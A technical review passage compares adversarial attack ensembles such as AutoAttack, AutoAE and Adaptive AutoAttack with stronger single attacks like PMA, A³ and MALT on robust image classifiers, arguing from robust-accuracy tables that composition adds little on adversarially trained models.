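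These differences are also between ensembles, so they don't measure the gain from composition over a single attack. On Carmon and colleagues' model, AutoAE left robust accuracy at 59.38%, compared with 59.54% for APGD-T alone in Croce and Hein's evaluation. The gain over a strong single attack was 0.16 points, or 16 images. On the Engstrom ℓ2 model, AutoAE, AutoAttack and APGD-T alone all left robust accuracy at 69.24%.

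Liu and colleagues don't report how many images AutoAE and AutoAttack break together, so a small net difference could still hide larger disagreements.

Two of Liu and colleagues' results are hard to believe. One is the 3.28-point lead on an ordinary adversarially trained ℓ2 model by Rice and colleagues, since no other ℓ2 model showed a lead above 0.1. The other is the 46.3% robust accuracy they report for an ensemble built specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model, which their general ensemble left at 66.53%. The special ensemble consists of MT, APGD-CE, CW and FAB, and only CW is missing from the general one. An untargeted CW attack is unlikely to break about 2,000 images that withstand MT, which tries wrong classes one by one with a very similar objective. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to selecting the attacks on a stronger model, but an error in the evaluation seems more likely.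 Neither result should count as a gain from combining attacks until someone reproduces it.

The ImageNet leads are more plausible, since AutoAE beat AutoAttack on all five models. The largest lead was on a model by Wong and colleagues, where robust accuracy was 26.24% under AutoAttack and 24.80% under AutoAE, a difference of 72 images. AutoAttack never targets some classes, but this probably doesn't fully explain the leads, because it also leaves 90 classes untargeted on CIFAR-100, where AutoAE's lead was no larger than on CIFAR-10.

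More recent models also show little sign of a large weakness that AutoAttack misses. For the top CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, RobustBench lists 73.71% robust accuracy as both the AutoAttack result and the best known one. For the top CIFAR-100 model, it lists 42.67% under AutoAttack and 42.66% under a later attack, a difference of one image.

### Minimum-norm attacks and the attack frontier

AutoAE works at one perturbation budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* uses minimum-norm attacks. Like FAB, they look for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. If d(x) is the size of the smallest successful change found for image x, robust accuracy at any budget ε is

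ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε.

If the smallest successful changes to five images are 1, 2, 5, 9 and 12 levels, two images survive at a budget of eight levels, so robust accuracy is 40%. If another attack finds a successful change of seven levels for the fourth image, robust accuracy at eight levels drops to 20%. If it instead finds one of ten levels for the fifth image, robust accuracy at eight levels stays at 40%, but the curve is lower between ten and twelve.

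The attack frontier is the best curve from AttackBench's optimality score. For each image, it uses the smallest change that any attack in the pool found. Here the pool includes random restarts of most attacks and targeted runs against nine classes, each with up to 1,000 queries. The frontier therefore comes from a very large ensemble, but it is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Scionis, Melis and their co-authors added a minimum-norm version of APGD to the pool. It keeps APGD's gradient steps but adjusts the perturbation budget for each image as it runs. The budget shrinks toward the size of the best perturbation so far after a success and grows otherwise.

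A greedy rule much like AutoAE's then built the ensembles. At each step, it raised the number of queries for one attack, choosing the increase that most improved average optimality per added query. The selection used 17 models, and another 13 were held out for testing. The resulting ensembles had 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, with each larger one containing the smaller ones.

Under ℓ∞, repeating a strong attack was more effective per query than adding different attacks for most of the increase from 4,000 to 12,000 queries. The 4,000-query ensemble consists of FMN, a minimum-norm gradient attack, and the new APGD with two objectives. At 8,000 queries, the rule could have added different attacks, but it used 3,800 of the 4,000 additional queries for random restarts of APGD. It added a new method only at 12,000 queries, when it gave 3,500 queries to a gradient attack called PDPGD. At the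 usual budgets, this last step lowered robust accuracy on the held-out models by less than 0.1 points on average.

### The 2026 ensembles against AutoAttack

The table shows on how many of the 13 held-out models each ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. The average lead is in points of robust accuracy at the usual budget, and a negative figure means AutoAttack was stronger.

| Norm | Queries | At least as strong at the usual ε | Average lead at the usual ε | At least as strong over the whole curve |
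|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4,000 | 4 of 13 | −0.3 | 9 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 8,000 | 5 of 13 | −0.3 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 12,000 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 4,000 | 13 of 13 | 1.0 | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 8,000 | 13 of 13 | 1.4 | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12,000 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ1 | 4,000 | 2 of 13 | −0.9 | 8 of 13 |
| ℓ1 | 8,000 | 7 of 13 | 0.2 | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ1 | 12,000 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 | 13 of 13 |

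Under ℓ∞ at the usual budget, the 12,000-query ensemble beat AutoAttack on only one model, by 0.2 points, tied on four, and lost on eight, by up to 0.9 points. It was tuned to the whole curve rather than to this budget alone, but even allowing for that, it found almost nothing here that AutoAttack had missed.

Optimizing the ensembles appears to help under ℓ2, but the gains may not extend to models trained against ℓ2 perturbations. Of the 13 held-out models, 12 were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and the other against changes to a limited number of pixels. The four CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 perturbations were all in the selection set, and the ensembles gained nothing on them. The largest ℓ2 gains, between 3.9 and 4.8 points, are on three ImageNet models. The same caution applies to the ℓ1 results.

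The ImageNet results under ℓ∞ also differ from AutoAE's. The 12,000-query ensemble beat AutoAttack by 0.5 points on Wong and colleagues' model, which was in the selection set, so both methods found some adversarial examples there that AutoAttack misses. But on what appears to be the same Engstrom ImageNet model, AutoAE led AutoAttack by 0.36 points, while the 12,000-query ensemble trailed AutoAttack by 0.9. Targeted runs may explain part of this difference. AutoAE spends more than half its iterations on MT, while the 12,000-query ensemble gives targeted runs only 100 queries under ℓ∞. A greedy rule can undervalue targeted runs because each target class adds few images, even if all nine together add many.

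### How close one attack comes to the frontier

*Adversarial Frontiers* doesn't report scores for single attacks, so it cannot show how much its ensembles gain over their strongest member. Cinà and colleagues do report such scores, though with different models and a different pool. These are the best averages for a single attack:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 97.6% (APGD-T) | 99.2% (APGD-T) |
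| ℓ2 | 92.9% (DDN) | 98.6% (DDN) |

No single attack reached 100%, which Cinà and colleagues take as a sign that combining attacks could improve evaluations. But their five CIFAR-10 models include an undefended network and Xiao and colleagues' defense with masked gradients, and such models lower the average. APGD-T alone reached 99.8% on an adversarially trained model by Wang and colleagues, and the 12,000-query ensemble scored 99.7% on a model from the same paper. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 pool includes many restarts and targeted runs, which probably set a stricter frontier. Still, they suggest that an ensemble can add very little to one good attack on such a model.

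A better single attack could also account for much of the ℓ2 gain on ImageNet. On the five held-out ImageNet models, AutoAttack's optimality averages 95.8% and the 12,000-query ensemble's averages 99.3%. In Cinà and colleagues' tests, DDN alone averaged 98.6%, compared with 95.9% for the best version of untargeted APGD. DDN was in the 2026 pool, but the greedy rule never chose it for ℓ2, presumably because other attacks in the ensemble already broke most of the same images at similar distances. Running DDN alone on the 13 held-out models would show how much of the lead over AutoAttack requires an ensemble.

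### Gains at other perturbation budgets

An ensemble can gain more at other perturbation budgets than at the usual one. On five of the 13 held-out models, AutoAttack was stronger than the 12,000-query ensemble at the usual ℓ∞ budget but weaker over the whole curve. The clearest case is an ImageNet model by Singh and colleagues, on which AutoAttack left robust accuracy 0.2 points lower at 4/255 but had an optimality of 98.3%, against 99.2% for the ensemble. AutoAttack must therefore have left noticeably higher robust accuracy than the ensemble did at some other budgets.

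The average gain over the curve is still small. From the definition of optimality, it follows that

average gain in robust accuracy = difference in optimality × (ρ − average accuracy on the frontier),

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images and the averages run over all budgets up to the one at which the frontier reaches zero. The factor in parentheses is always below 1. On Singh and colleagues' model, the average gain is therefore less than one point. Across all 13 models under ℓ∞, optimality averages 99.6% for the ensemble and 99.2% for AutoAttack, so the average gain is below 0.4 points. It could be larger at a particular budget, but only if it is smaller elsewhere.

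Even these differences are uncertain, because AutoAttack does not produce a curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. These lines make AutoAttack look weaker than it is where the true curve flattens toward zero, and stronger where the curve bends the other way. With so few points, such errors could be as large as a difference of a few tenths of a percent. Running AutoAttack at more budgets on the five models where the order reverses would show whether the ensemble's lead there is real.

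## Better single attacks against ensembles

On well-defended models, AutoAttack gained little over APGD-T, and ensembles chosen by algorithm gained little over AutoAttack. One explanation for both results is that ensembles help mainly when their component attacks are weak. If so, a strong enough single attack should match AutoAttack, and adding other attacks to that one should break few more images. Since 2022, several groups have built stronger single attacks, mostly to save time, and their results can be used to test both predictions.

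### The probability margin

Cross-entropy can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of the same image. For the first, the model assigns 30.2% to the true class and 20.2% to the most likely wrong class, so the attack fails. For the second, it assigns 34.7% and 57.5%, so the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so it is higher for the first version (1.20) than for the second (1.06), and an attack that maximizes it would keep the first.

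The Probability Margin Attack (PMA), from Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, maximizes the difference between the two probabilities instead:

L = p_max − p_y,

where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_max the highest probability of any wrong class. In the example, L is −0.10 for the failure and 0.23 for the success. Like the CW objective, it is positive only when the model is wrong, but it uses probabilities instead of logits.

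Its gradient combines the gradients of two older objectives. Untargeted cross-entropy, −log p_y, pushes the true class down. Targeted cross-entropy, log p_max, pulls the best wrong class up. The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇L = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max).

In the four-class model with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.86 for the untargeted part and 0.12 for the targeted part, so the attack starts out much like ordinary cross-entropy. As the image approaches the decision boundary, the two probabilities become equal and so do the weights. An equally weighted sum of the two objectives is log p_max − log p_y, which is the CW objective. The loss therefore depends on all wrong classes early on and mainly on one of them near the end.

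The probability margin doesn't cure the scaling problem, however. Multiplying all logits by 100 makes its gradient vanish just as it does for cross-entropy.

PMA takes 100 steps in two stages:

1. Start from random noise within the budget. For 25 steps, use only one of the two terms. Odd-numbered runs lower p_y and even-numbered runs raise p_max, so the standard single run lowers p_y.
2. Continue from the resulting image for 75 steps with the full loss.

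In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls to zero along a cosine curve. Xie and colleagues describe the first stage as a good initialization for the second. But because the second stage's first step is 2ε, the position where the first stage ends affects the second mostly through the gradient there. The same may be true in CAA.

### PMA against AutoAttack and larger ensembles

Xie and colleagues tested PMA under ℓ∞ on 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet. They also built two ensembles. PMA+ combines PMA with APGD-T, and a larger ensemble, tested only on CIFAR-10, combines PMA with 16 other attacks. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the models.

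| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PMA | AutoAttack | PMA+ | 17 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.98% | 71.10% | 71.10% | 71.05% | 71.00% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.60% | 70.67% | 70.70% | 70.61% | 70.56% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 69.56% | 66.80% | 66.59% | 66.57% | 66.52% |
| Mixed classifier, CIFAR-10 | 74.96% | 68.43% | 68.06% | 67.91% | 67.07% |
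| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 42.83% | 42.68% | 42.63% | – |
| Swin-L transformer, ImageNet | 59.47% | 57.35% | 57.26% | 57.20% | – |
| Mixed classifier, ImageNet | 67.55% | 58.65% | 58.31% | 58.22% | – |

On the ten CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack beats PGD with cross-entropy by 2.2 to 6.9 points. PMA, which uses the same 100 steps as PGD, closes more than 90% of that gap on each model. Across all 29 models, PMA trails AutoAttack by a median of 0.10 points and at most 0.37. It is slightly stronger than AutoAttack on two models and ties it on a third. So the first prediction largely holds, although PMA does not quite replace AutoAttack.

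The second prediction holds less clearly. PMA+ beats AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and beats PMA alone by a median of 0.15 points. AutoAttack gained less than that median over its own strongest component on most models in 2020. But APGD-T takes up to 900 steps and PMA only 100, so part of PMA+'s gain over PMA may come from the extra computation. Xie and colleagues report APGD-T only in combination with PMA, so it is also unclear which attack is stronger alone on these models. If APGD-T is, PMA+ beats its strongest component by a median of less than 0.15 points.

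They did not try a longer PMA run, but they did split the 100 steps among several restarts, which made the attack weaker. With five restarts of 20 steps each, robust accuracy rose by 0.23 to 0.46 points on the six models tested. Restarts therefore don't help when the total is this small, but these results don't show how PMA would perform with 1,000 steps.

Adding a weak attack to PMA barely helps. PGD with cross-entropy broke no further images on six of the ten CIFAR-10 models, and at most three on the others. The largest ensemble adds 15 attacks to PMA+, but these broke at most eight more images out of 10,000 on nine of the ten models.

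The tenth model is the mixed classifier, which combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. They broke 84 more there. PMA alone is 1.36 points weaker than the full ensemble on this model, so Xie and colleagues' statement that one attack and 17 attacks differ by less than a point doesn't hold for it. On ImageNet, the largest gap between PMA and AutoAttack is also on a mixed classifier, from *MixedNUTS* (2024). *MixedNUTS* used all of AutoAttack to test the mixture, but left out FAB and Square when estimating margins on the ordinary robust network, because these attacks rarely broke images that APGD could not.

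*Adversarial Frontiers* argues that no single attack can be expected to come equally close to the best known result on all images and models. The results on the mixed classifiers support this, but on the other 27 models PMA was at most 0.31 points behind AutoAttack.

### A million images

A test set of 10,000 images may contain too few hard cases to show how single attacks and ensembles differ. Xie and colleagues therefore assembled CC1M, a million images from a collection of captioned web pictures. They removed placeholders and icons, then discarded outliers based on how unusual each image's neighborhood is in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

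The CC1M images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counts as successful if it changes the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. By this measure, the accuracy of the top five ImageNet models under PMA falls from above 59% on the ImageNet test set to below 19% on CC1M. Most of this drop probably occurs because many web images show things that belong to no ImageNet class, so the original prediction is a guess that a small change can easily alter.

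The choice of single attack matters more here than on the usual test sets. On CC1M, PMA leaves accuracy 3.6 to 11.9 points lower than PGD with cross-entropy does. The gap between PMA and AutoAttack is much smaller:

| ImageNet model | PMA | AutoAttack | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 16.54% | 16.30% | 0.24 |
| Mixed classifier | 17.40% | 16.64% | 0.76 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 16.92% | 16.78% | 0.14 |
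| ConvNeXt-L with an added convolutional stem | 18.00% | 17.58% | 0.42 |
| Swin-B | 16.64% | 16.54% | 0.10 |

Nobody has yet compared a single attack with an ensemble on a million images. Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a random 10,000 images because the whole set would have taken months. The PMA column may come from a sample too. Of the 45 accuracies they list for nine attacks on these models, 44 end in an even digit. A sample of 5,000 images would produce that pattern, whereas a million images would give odd and even digits about equally often. If both attacks ran on the same images, the differences are small but probably real. If they ran on different samples, chance alone could produce differences of this size.

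### Learned starting directions

*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) keeps an existing objective, the CW margin, and improves the restarts. Its attack, Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), builds on ODI-PGD, which uses random starting directions. Each direction is a list of random numbers between −1 and 1, one per class. The first few steps push a class's logit up if its number is positive and down if it is negative.

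Liu, Cheng and colleagues ran ODI-PGD with 50 restarts on 11 defended models and examined which starting directions succeeded. On most models, the successful directions tended to lower the true class's score and raise the score of the class that the model eventually chose. On a few, they raised both scores, and on Jin and Rinard's defense they raised the true class's score and lowered the wrong one's. The researchers suggest that starting in what looks like the wrong direction works on these defenses because they mask their gradients.

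A³ uses these regularities as follows:

1. Attack every image once from a random direction, and add up the directions that led to successes.
2. For each class, record whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. In later restarts, draw the true class's number from a range that leans toward its recorded sign. Pick one other class at random and set its number to 0.8 or −0.8, again following the sign. Leave the rest random.
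4. Before each restart, rank the images by how close the attack has come to fooling the model, and drop the ones that resist most. The share dropped rises by ten percentage points per restart up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%. The images that remain get more steps, starting at 25 and rising to 50.

Dropped images count as correctly classified, so dropping them early can only weaken the attack on those images. It helps overall because the saved steps go to images that the attack is close to making the model misclassify. To check this, Liu, Cheng and colleagues attacked five models for 2,000 iterations and tracked the images that were eventually misclassified. These images were in the top 60% by loss after 100 iterations, and in the top 5% or higher later.

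Liu, Cheng and colleagues then compared A³ with AutoAttack on 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 models, with the same settings throughout. A³ was stronger on all 47, by a median of 0.09 points. Its lead was between 0.02 and 0.16 points on 41 models and between 0.22 and 0.46 points on the other six. They suspect gradient masking in four of those six. On 13 further models, including ℓ2 models and models for ImageNet and MNIST, A³ led by 0 to 0.14 points.

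The results on Carmon and colleagues' model show how small these leads are. A³ left 59.42% robust accuracy, breaking 11 more images than AutoAttack but four fewer than the strongest combinations so far, AutoAE and a CAA sequence found by searching on this model. Different groups ran these tests, and small differences in software could account for a few images.

A³ also needs much less computation than AutoAttack, with 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes on average. On Carmon and colleagues' model, it used 4.1 million forward and 2.0 million backward passes, compared with 47.1 and 11.7 million for AutoAttack. Much of this reduction comes from leaving out Square, which uses 5,000 forward passes on each image it fails to break. APGD-T alone would need at least 5.4 million passes of each kind, since it tries nine targets for 100 iterations on every image that survives.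 A³ therefore reduces computation by a factor of about two relative to APGD-T, rather than ten. Its advantage over AutoAttack is also smaller on defenses with misleading gradients. On Feature Scatter, one such defense, A³ used 2.7 times fewer forward passes and only 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

In ablation tests with 150 iterations per image, learned starting directions lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.18 points more than random ones on seven ordinary robust models, and by 0.39 to 2.51 points more on four defenses with suspicious gradients. Reversing the learned directions made the attack weaker than ODI-PGD on all 11 models, by up to 14.8 points.

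Starting points therefore matter even on robust models, but this only partly supports the argument behind attack sequences. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, PGD from random noise left 60.65% robust accuracy after 500 iterations. Pushing the outputs in random directions first lowered this to 59.74%, and the learned directions and early dropping together brought it to 59.51%. Most of the improvement came from using starting points with varied model outputs, which doesn't require another attack's failed attempts.

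### Better target classes

*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack similar to APGD-T. It targets several wrong classes in turn and uses APGD's step-size rule, but maximizes the logit difference z_t − z_y without normalizing it. The full version, MM+, tries up to nine targets for 100 steps each. On four adversarially trained models, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the street-number dataset SVHN, it left robust accuracy the same as AutoAttack did or up to 0.07 points lower. A fast version with three targets and 20 steps each was 0.44 to 1.79 points weaker than AutoAttack.

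Gao and colleagues also compared which images each objective broke, which most papers don't report. They ran 20-step PGD against every wrong class on one CIFAR-10 model. The model misclassified 5,219 of the 10,000 images under the plain difference of logits, including those it got wrong without an attack, and 5,078 under APGD-T's objective. The plain difference had missed only two of those 5,078. Combining the two objectives would gain 0.02 points over the plain difference alone, although their separate results differ by 1.41 points. None of the other five objectives they tried added more than five images.

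But the best objective depends on the rest of the attack. In this test, the plain difference of logits broke 47 more images than the difference of probabilities, while in Xie and colleagues' tests the probability margin was better on every model. A likely reason is that their attack was untargeted. A loss that weighs all classes helps an untargeted attack find a good target, but it doesn't help when separate runs already target every class.

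AutoAttack's nine targets leave most classes untried on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the choice of targets matters more there. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) choose the nine by estimated distance to the decision boundary instead of by logit. For each of the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, MALT divides the logit gap to the true class by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. It does this once, on the original image, whereas FAB makes the same kind of estimate at every step. Suppose one class trails the true class by 2 and the gradient difference has length 4, while another trails by 3 and the gradient difference has length 10. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so the second class is the better target despite its lower logit. MALT then runs APGD against the nine closest classes.

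MALT matched or beat AutoAttack on all nine models tested, by 0 to 0.07 percentage points, with 1,900 passes per surviving image instead of 9,727. On the five ImageNet models, the lead was one to three images out of 5,000. Melamed and colleagues also report that MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, so better targeting could replace whatever FAB, Square and untargeted APGD contributed.

These results also bear on the larger ImageNet gaps that Mao and colleagues found for CAA and that AutoAE showed on older models. One possible explanation for those gaps was that AutoAttack does not target 990 of the classes. MALT did succeed on some images by targeting these classes, including one whose logit ranked 52nd, but such images were very rare on these newer models. Ranking all the classes instead of the top 100 left robust accuracy on one of these models unchanged at 59.84%. Poor targeting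 is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of one or two points, unless the older models differ a lot in this respect.

### Composition inside a single attack

One could object that these attacks succeed because they are ensembles or sequences under another name.

| Attack | What it combines | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PMA | two objectives, one after the other | 0.03 lower to 0.37 higher on 29 models |
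| A³ | many starts, guided by earlier successes | 0.02 to 0.46 lower on 47 models |
| MM+ | nine target classes | 0 to 0.07 lower on 4 models |
| MALT | nine target classes | 0 to 0.07 lower on 9 models |

If a single attack is one algorithm with one objective and fixed settings, MM+ and MALT qualify as long as one states their nine targets. PMA doesn't strictly qualify, because it changes its objective after 25 steps and continues from the image it has reached, which makes it a short attack sequence. A³ keeps the same main objective but adjusts its starting points to the model under test. SDM, the attack by Liu, Hu and colleagues, is even more of a sequence than PMA. It first lowers the probability of the true class, then switches to objectives that push down the strongest competing classes, and repeats the whole cycle, with every stage starting from the previous stage's output.

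PMA's internal composition seems to make it a stronger attack. Plain PGD with the same loss and 100 steps left robust accuracy 0.52 to 1.06 points higher than PMA on the 29 models. Each of these differences is larger than AutoAttack's biggest lead over PMA. The step sizes may also have differed, so the switch of objective may not explain the full difference.

But a 100-step attack can come close to AutoAttack without switching objectives. Xie and colleagues also ran plain PGD with MIFPE, a loss designed to limit the effect of rounding errors on the gradient. This attack uses one objective and never starts from an earlier stage's image, yet it came within 0.12 to 0.53 points of AutoAttack on the 27 models that are not mixed classifiers. On the two mixed classifiers, it trailed by 0.90 and 4.22 points. MM+ and MALT closed the remaining gap on the models they were tested on by using more steps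 on more targets, again without changing the objective. Switching objectives within a run therefore seems to save steps on robust models, but it doesn't seem necessary to match AutoAttack.

The objection weakens the label "single" more than it weakens the explanation that ensembles win because their parts are weak. Nine targeted runs are an ensemble if each run is counted separately, and so are the restarts of A³. These attacks would be weaker without the extra runs and restarts. But all the variety that helped on robust models came from running one method, gradient steps, with different target classes, starting points or objectives. A³, MM+ and MALT matched or beat AutoAttack on ordinary robust models without using anything like FAB or Square.

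## Weak and unusual defenses: the coverage argument

On ordinary adversarially trained models, gradient steps with a good objective are enough to match AutoAttack. Other defenses reject suspicious images, randomize their inputs or mask their gradients, and an attack that works on one of them may fail completely on another. This leads to another argument for composition:

1. Defenses fail in different ways.
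2. No fixed attack exploits all of these failures.
3. A search over many attacks therefore finds failures that any single attack misses.

As with the diversity argument, this implies a gain from composition only if several attacks break different images on the same defense. If the search just finds a different attack for each defense, one attack per defense would be enough.

### How thirteen defenses failed

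In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors substantially lowered the accuracy of thirteen defenses published at major machine learning conferences. The developers of nearly all of them had already tried attacks adapted to their own defense. The failures had different causes, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen:

- Xiao and colleagues' defense, called k-winners-take-all or k-WTA, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the output jumps between plateaus and the gradient describes only the current one. The successful attack averaged over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps.
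- A defense built on error-correcting codes passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). Mathematically this changes nothing, but it makes the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the step broke the defense.
- A detector by Hu and colleagues accepts an image only if the prediction survives random noise and a few gradient steps can still change it. The successful attack created a high-confidence adversarial example and then moved it back toward the original image until it passed both tests.

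These cases support the first two premises, but they give little support for composing attacks. Tramèr and colleagues kept each attack as close as they could to plain gradient descent on a suitable objective. On the adversarially trained version of k-WTA, their single attack left 0.16% robust accuracy, whereas AutoAttack's four general attacks together had left 18.50% on what appears to be the same model.

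### How Adaptive AutoAttack searches

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to automate part of this work. They noticed that hand-made attacks reuse many of the same parts, so they built a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that assembles attacks from such parts. (It is unrelated to Liu, Cheng and colleagues' A³, although both go by that abbreviation.)

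| Part | Choices |
|---|---|
| Attack | FGSM, PGD, APGD, DeepFool, CW, FAB, Square, NES |
| Settings | step size, number of steps, random starts, restarts, number of gradients to average |
| Objective | cross-entropy, CW objective, difference-of-logits ratio, score of one class alone, distance to the logits of a real image from another class |
| Form of the objective | targeted, untargeted or the difference of the two; computed from logits or probabilities |
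| Change to the model | remove a layer, or replace its gradient with that of a simpler function |

DeepFool is an older attack that searches for a small change that moves an input across the decision boundary. NES estimates gradients from the model's outputs on many randomly perturbed copies of an image. Cross-entropy works only with probabilities, so the five objectives and their forms make 27 combinations.

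Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues, replaces a layer's gradient. If a defense rounds every color value to a multiple of ten, for example, the rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere, so PGD gets no direction from it. BPDA still passes the image through the real rounding step but computes the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. The slope is then 1, and PGD works again. Adaptive AutoAttack uses the changed model only to produce candidate images, and an attack succeeds only if its image fools the original model.

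The function BPDA substitutes for a layer has to resemble that layer. On a defense that re-encodes color values nonlinearly, 50 iterations of APGD-CE reduced robust accuracy to 18.5% when BPDA treated the encoding as the identity, and to 3.7% when it used a small learned network instead.

The search has five steps:

1. Try the possible gradient replacements and layer removals, using APGD-CE as a test attack. Keep the changed model on which it works best.
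2. Draw 100 images and test 64 combinations of attack, settings and objective. A statistical model fitted to the results so far proposes each new combination. If two break equally many images, the cross-entropy decides between them.
3. Keep the best 16 combinations and retest them on 200 images. Keep the best four of those, retest them on 400 images, and choose the best one.
4. Run it on all the images and set aside those it breaks.
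5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining images until there are three attacks.

The result is an ensemble, because every attack starts from the original image and the first success counts. Yao and colleagues call it a sequence of attacks, and they describe AutoAttack as a sequence in the same sense. The greedy rule resembles AutoAE's. The main differences are that Adaptive AutoAttack runs a new search for each defense, tunes every attack's settings and can alter the model.

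### Five models from the leaderboard

Yao and colleagues tested 24 defenses on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ budgets. Five were adversarially trained models then near the top of RobustBench. The last column gives the range over three independent searches.

| Model | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack, reported run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 62.80% | 62.79% | 62.79% to 62.83% |
| Wu and colleagues | 60.04% | 60.01% | 60.01% to 60.43% |
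| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | 59.64% | 59.56% | 59.22% to 59.56% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.51% | 59.51% to 59.54% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 57.14% | 57.16% | 57.11% to 57.24% |

In the reported runs, robust accuracy changed by −0.01, −0.03, −0.08, −0.02 and +0.02 points relative to AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues report a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.2 points, so these changes mean little. Over three runs, the search was consistently stronger than AutoAttack only on the model by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, by 0.27 points on average. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, APGD-T alone had reduced robust accuracy on Carmon and colleagues' model to 59.54%, so the search over eight attacks and 27 objectives fooled that model on three more images than APGD-T did.

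The choice of attacks also suggests that the first one accounted for nearly all of the success. On all five models, the search chose a form of APGD first and an older attack third, usually DeepFool. Yao and colleagues explain that if no candidate breaks any of the remaining sample images, the tie-breaking rule may select a weak attack.

The coverage argument's first premise seems to be false for this group, because these models fail in similar ways. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) relied on the same observation when choosing defenses for *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of automated attacks. They included only one or a few versions of adversarial training because, in their view, the dozens of variants differ in details that matter for training but not to an attacker.

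### Where the large gains are

Of the other 19 defenses, nine lost at least three points more to Adaptive AutoAttack than to AutoAttack under the standard settings.

| Defense | Budget | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | First attack chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues (rejects low-confidence images) | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% | Square, difference-of-logits ratio |
| Guo and colleagues (random input transformations) | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% | APGD, CW objective |
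| JEM with image compression and a gradient-masking layer | 8/255 | 15.27% | 5.24% | APGD, CW objective |
| JEM with random rotation | 8/255 | 22.29% | 13.45% | APGD, one class's score |
| k-WTA without adversarial training | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | APGD, one class's score |
| Wu and colleagues' model with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% | PGD, difference-of-logits ratio |
| Hu and colleagues (detector) | 8/255 | 6.25% | 3.07% | PGD, one class's score |
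| Metzen and colleagues (detector) | 4/255 | 6.17% | 3.04% | untargeted FAB |
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | Square, CW objective |

An unusual design does not guarantee a large gain. On the other ten defenses, the result ranged from 1.35 points lower than AutoAttack to 0.37 points higher. The search did worst relative to AutoAttack on Feature Scatter, a defense with misleading gradients.

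AutoAttack is also a poor baseline for some of these defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that AutoAttack isn't directly applicable to models that detect adversarial examples. Adaptive AutoAttack's component attacks don't account for the detector either, but its search keeps the attacks whose images get past the detector. A large gain over AutoAttack on such a model therefore mostly reflects AutoAttack's poor fit.

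One of the biggest gains came from a single attack. On an adversarially trained k-WTA model with a perturbation budget of 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% robust accuracy, and an ensemble of three attacks found by search left 63.56%. Yao and colleagues then raised the time limit from one second per image to 30, and searched for only one attack because of the computation required. The selected attack, NES, left 17.70%. NES averages over many perturbed copies of the image, much like the hand-made attack on k-WTA, and was presumably too slow for the original limit. Its result was 47 points lower than AutoAttack's and 46 points lower than the ensemble's, and none of that gain came from composition.

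Removing a layer explains another large gain. AutoAttack left plain JEM with 5.15% robust accuracy, and the compressed and masked version seemed about ten points more robust. The search removed both added layers before it chose any attack, and robust accuracy fell to 5.24%, almost the same as plain JEM's. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to removing the gradient-masking layer.

An attack that is usually weak can be the right one for a particular defense. Against Hu and colleagues' detector, the search selected PGD with an objective that uses only one class's score. This objective usually performs poorly, but here it avoids the overconfident predictions that the detector rejects.

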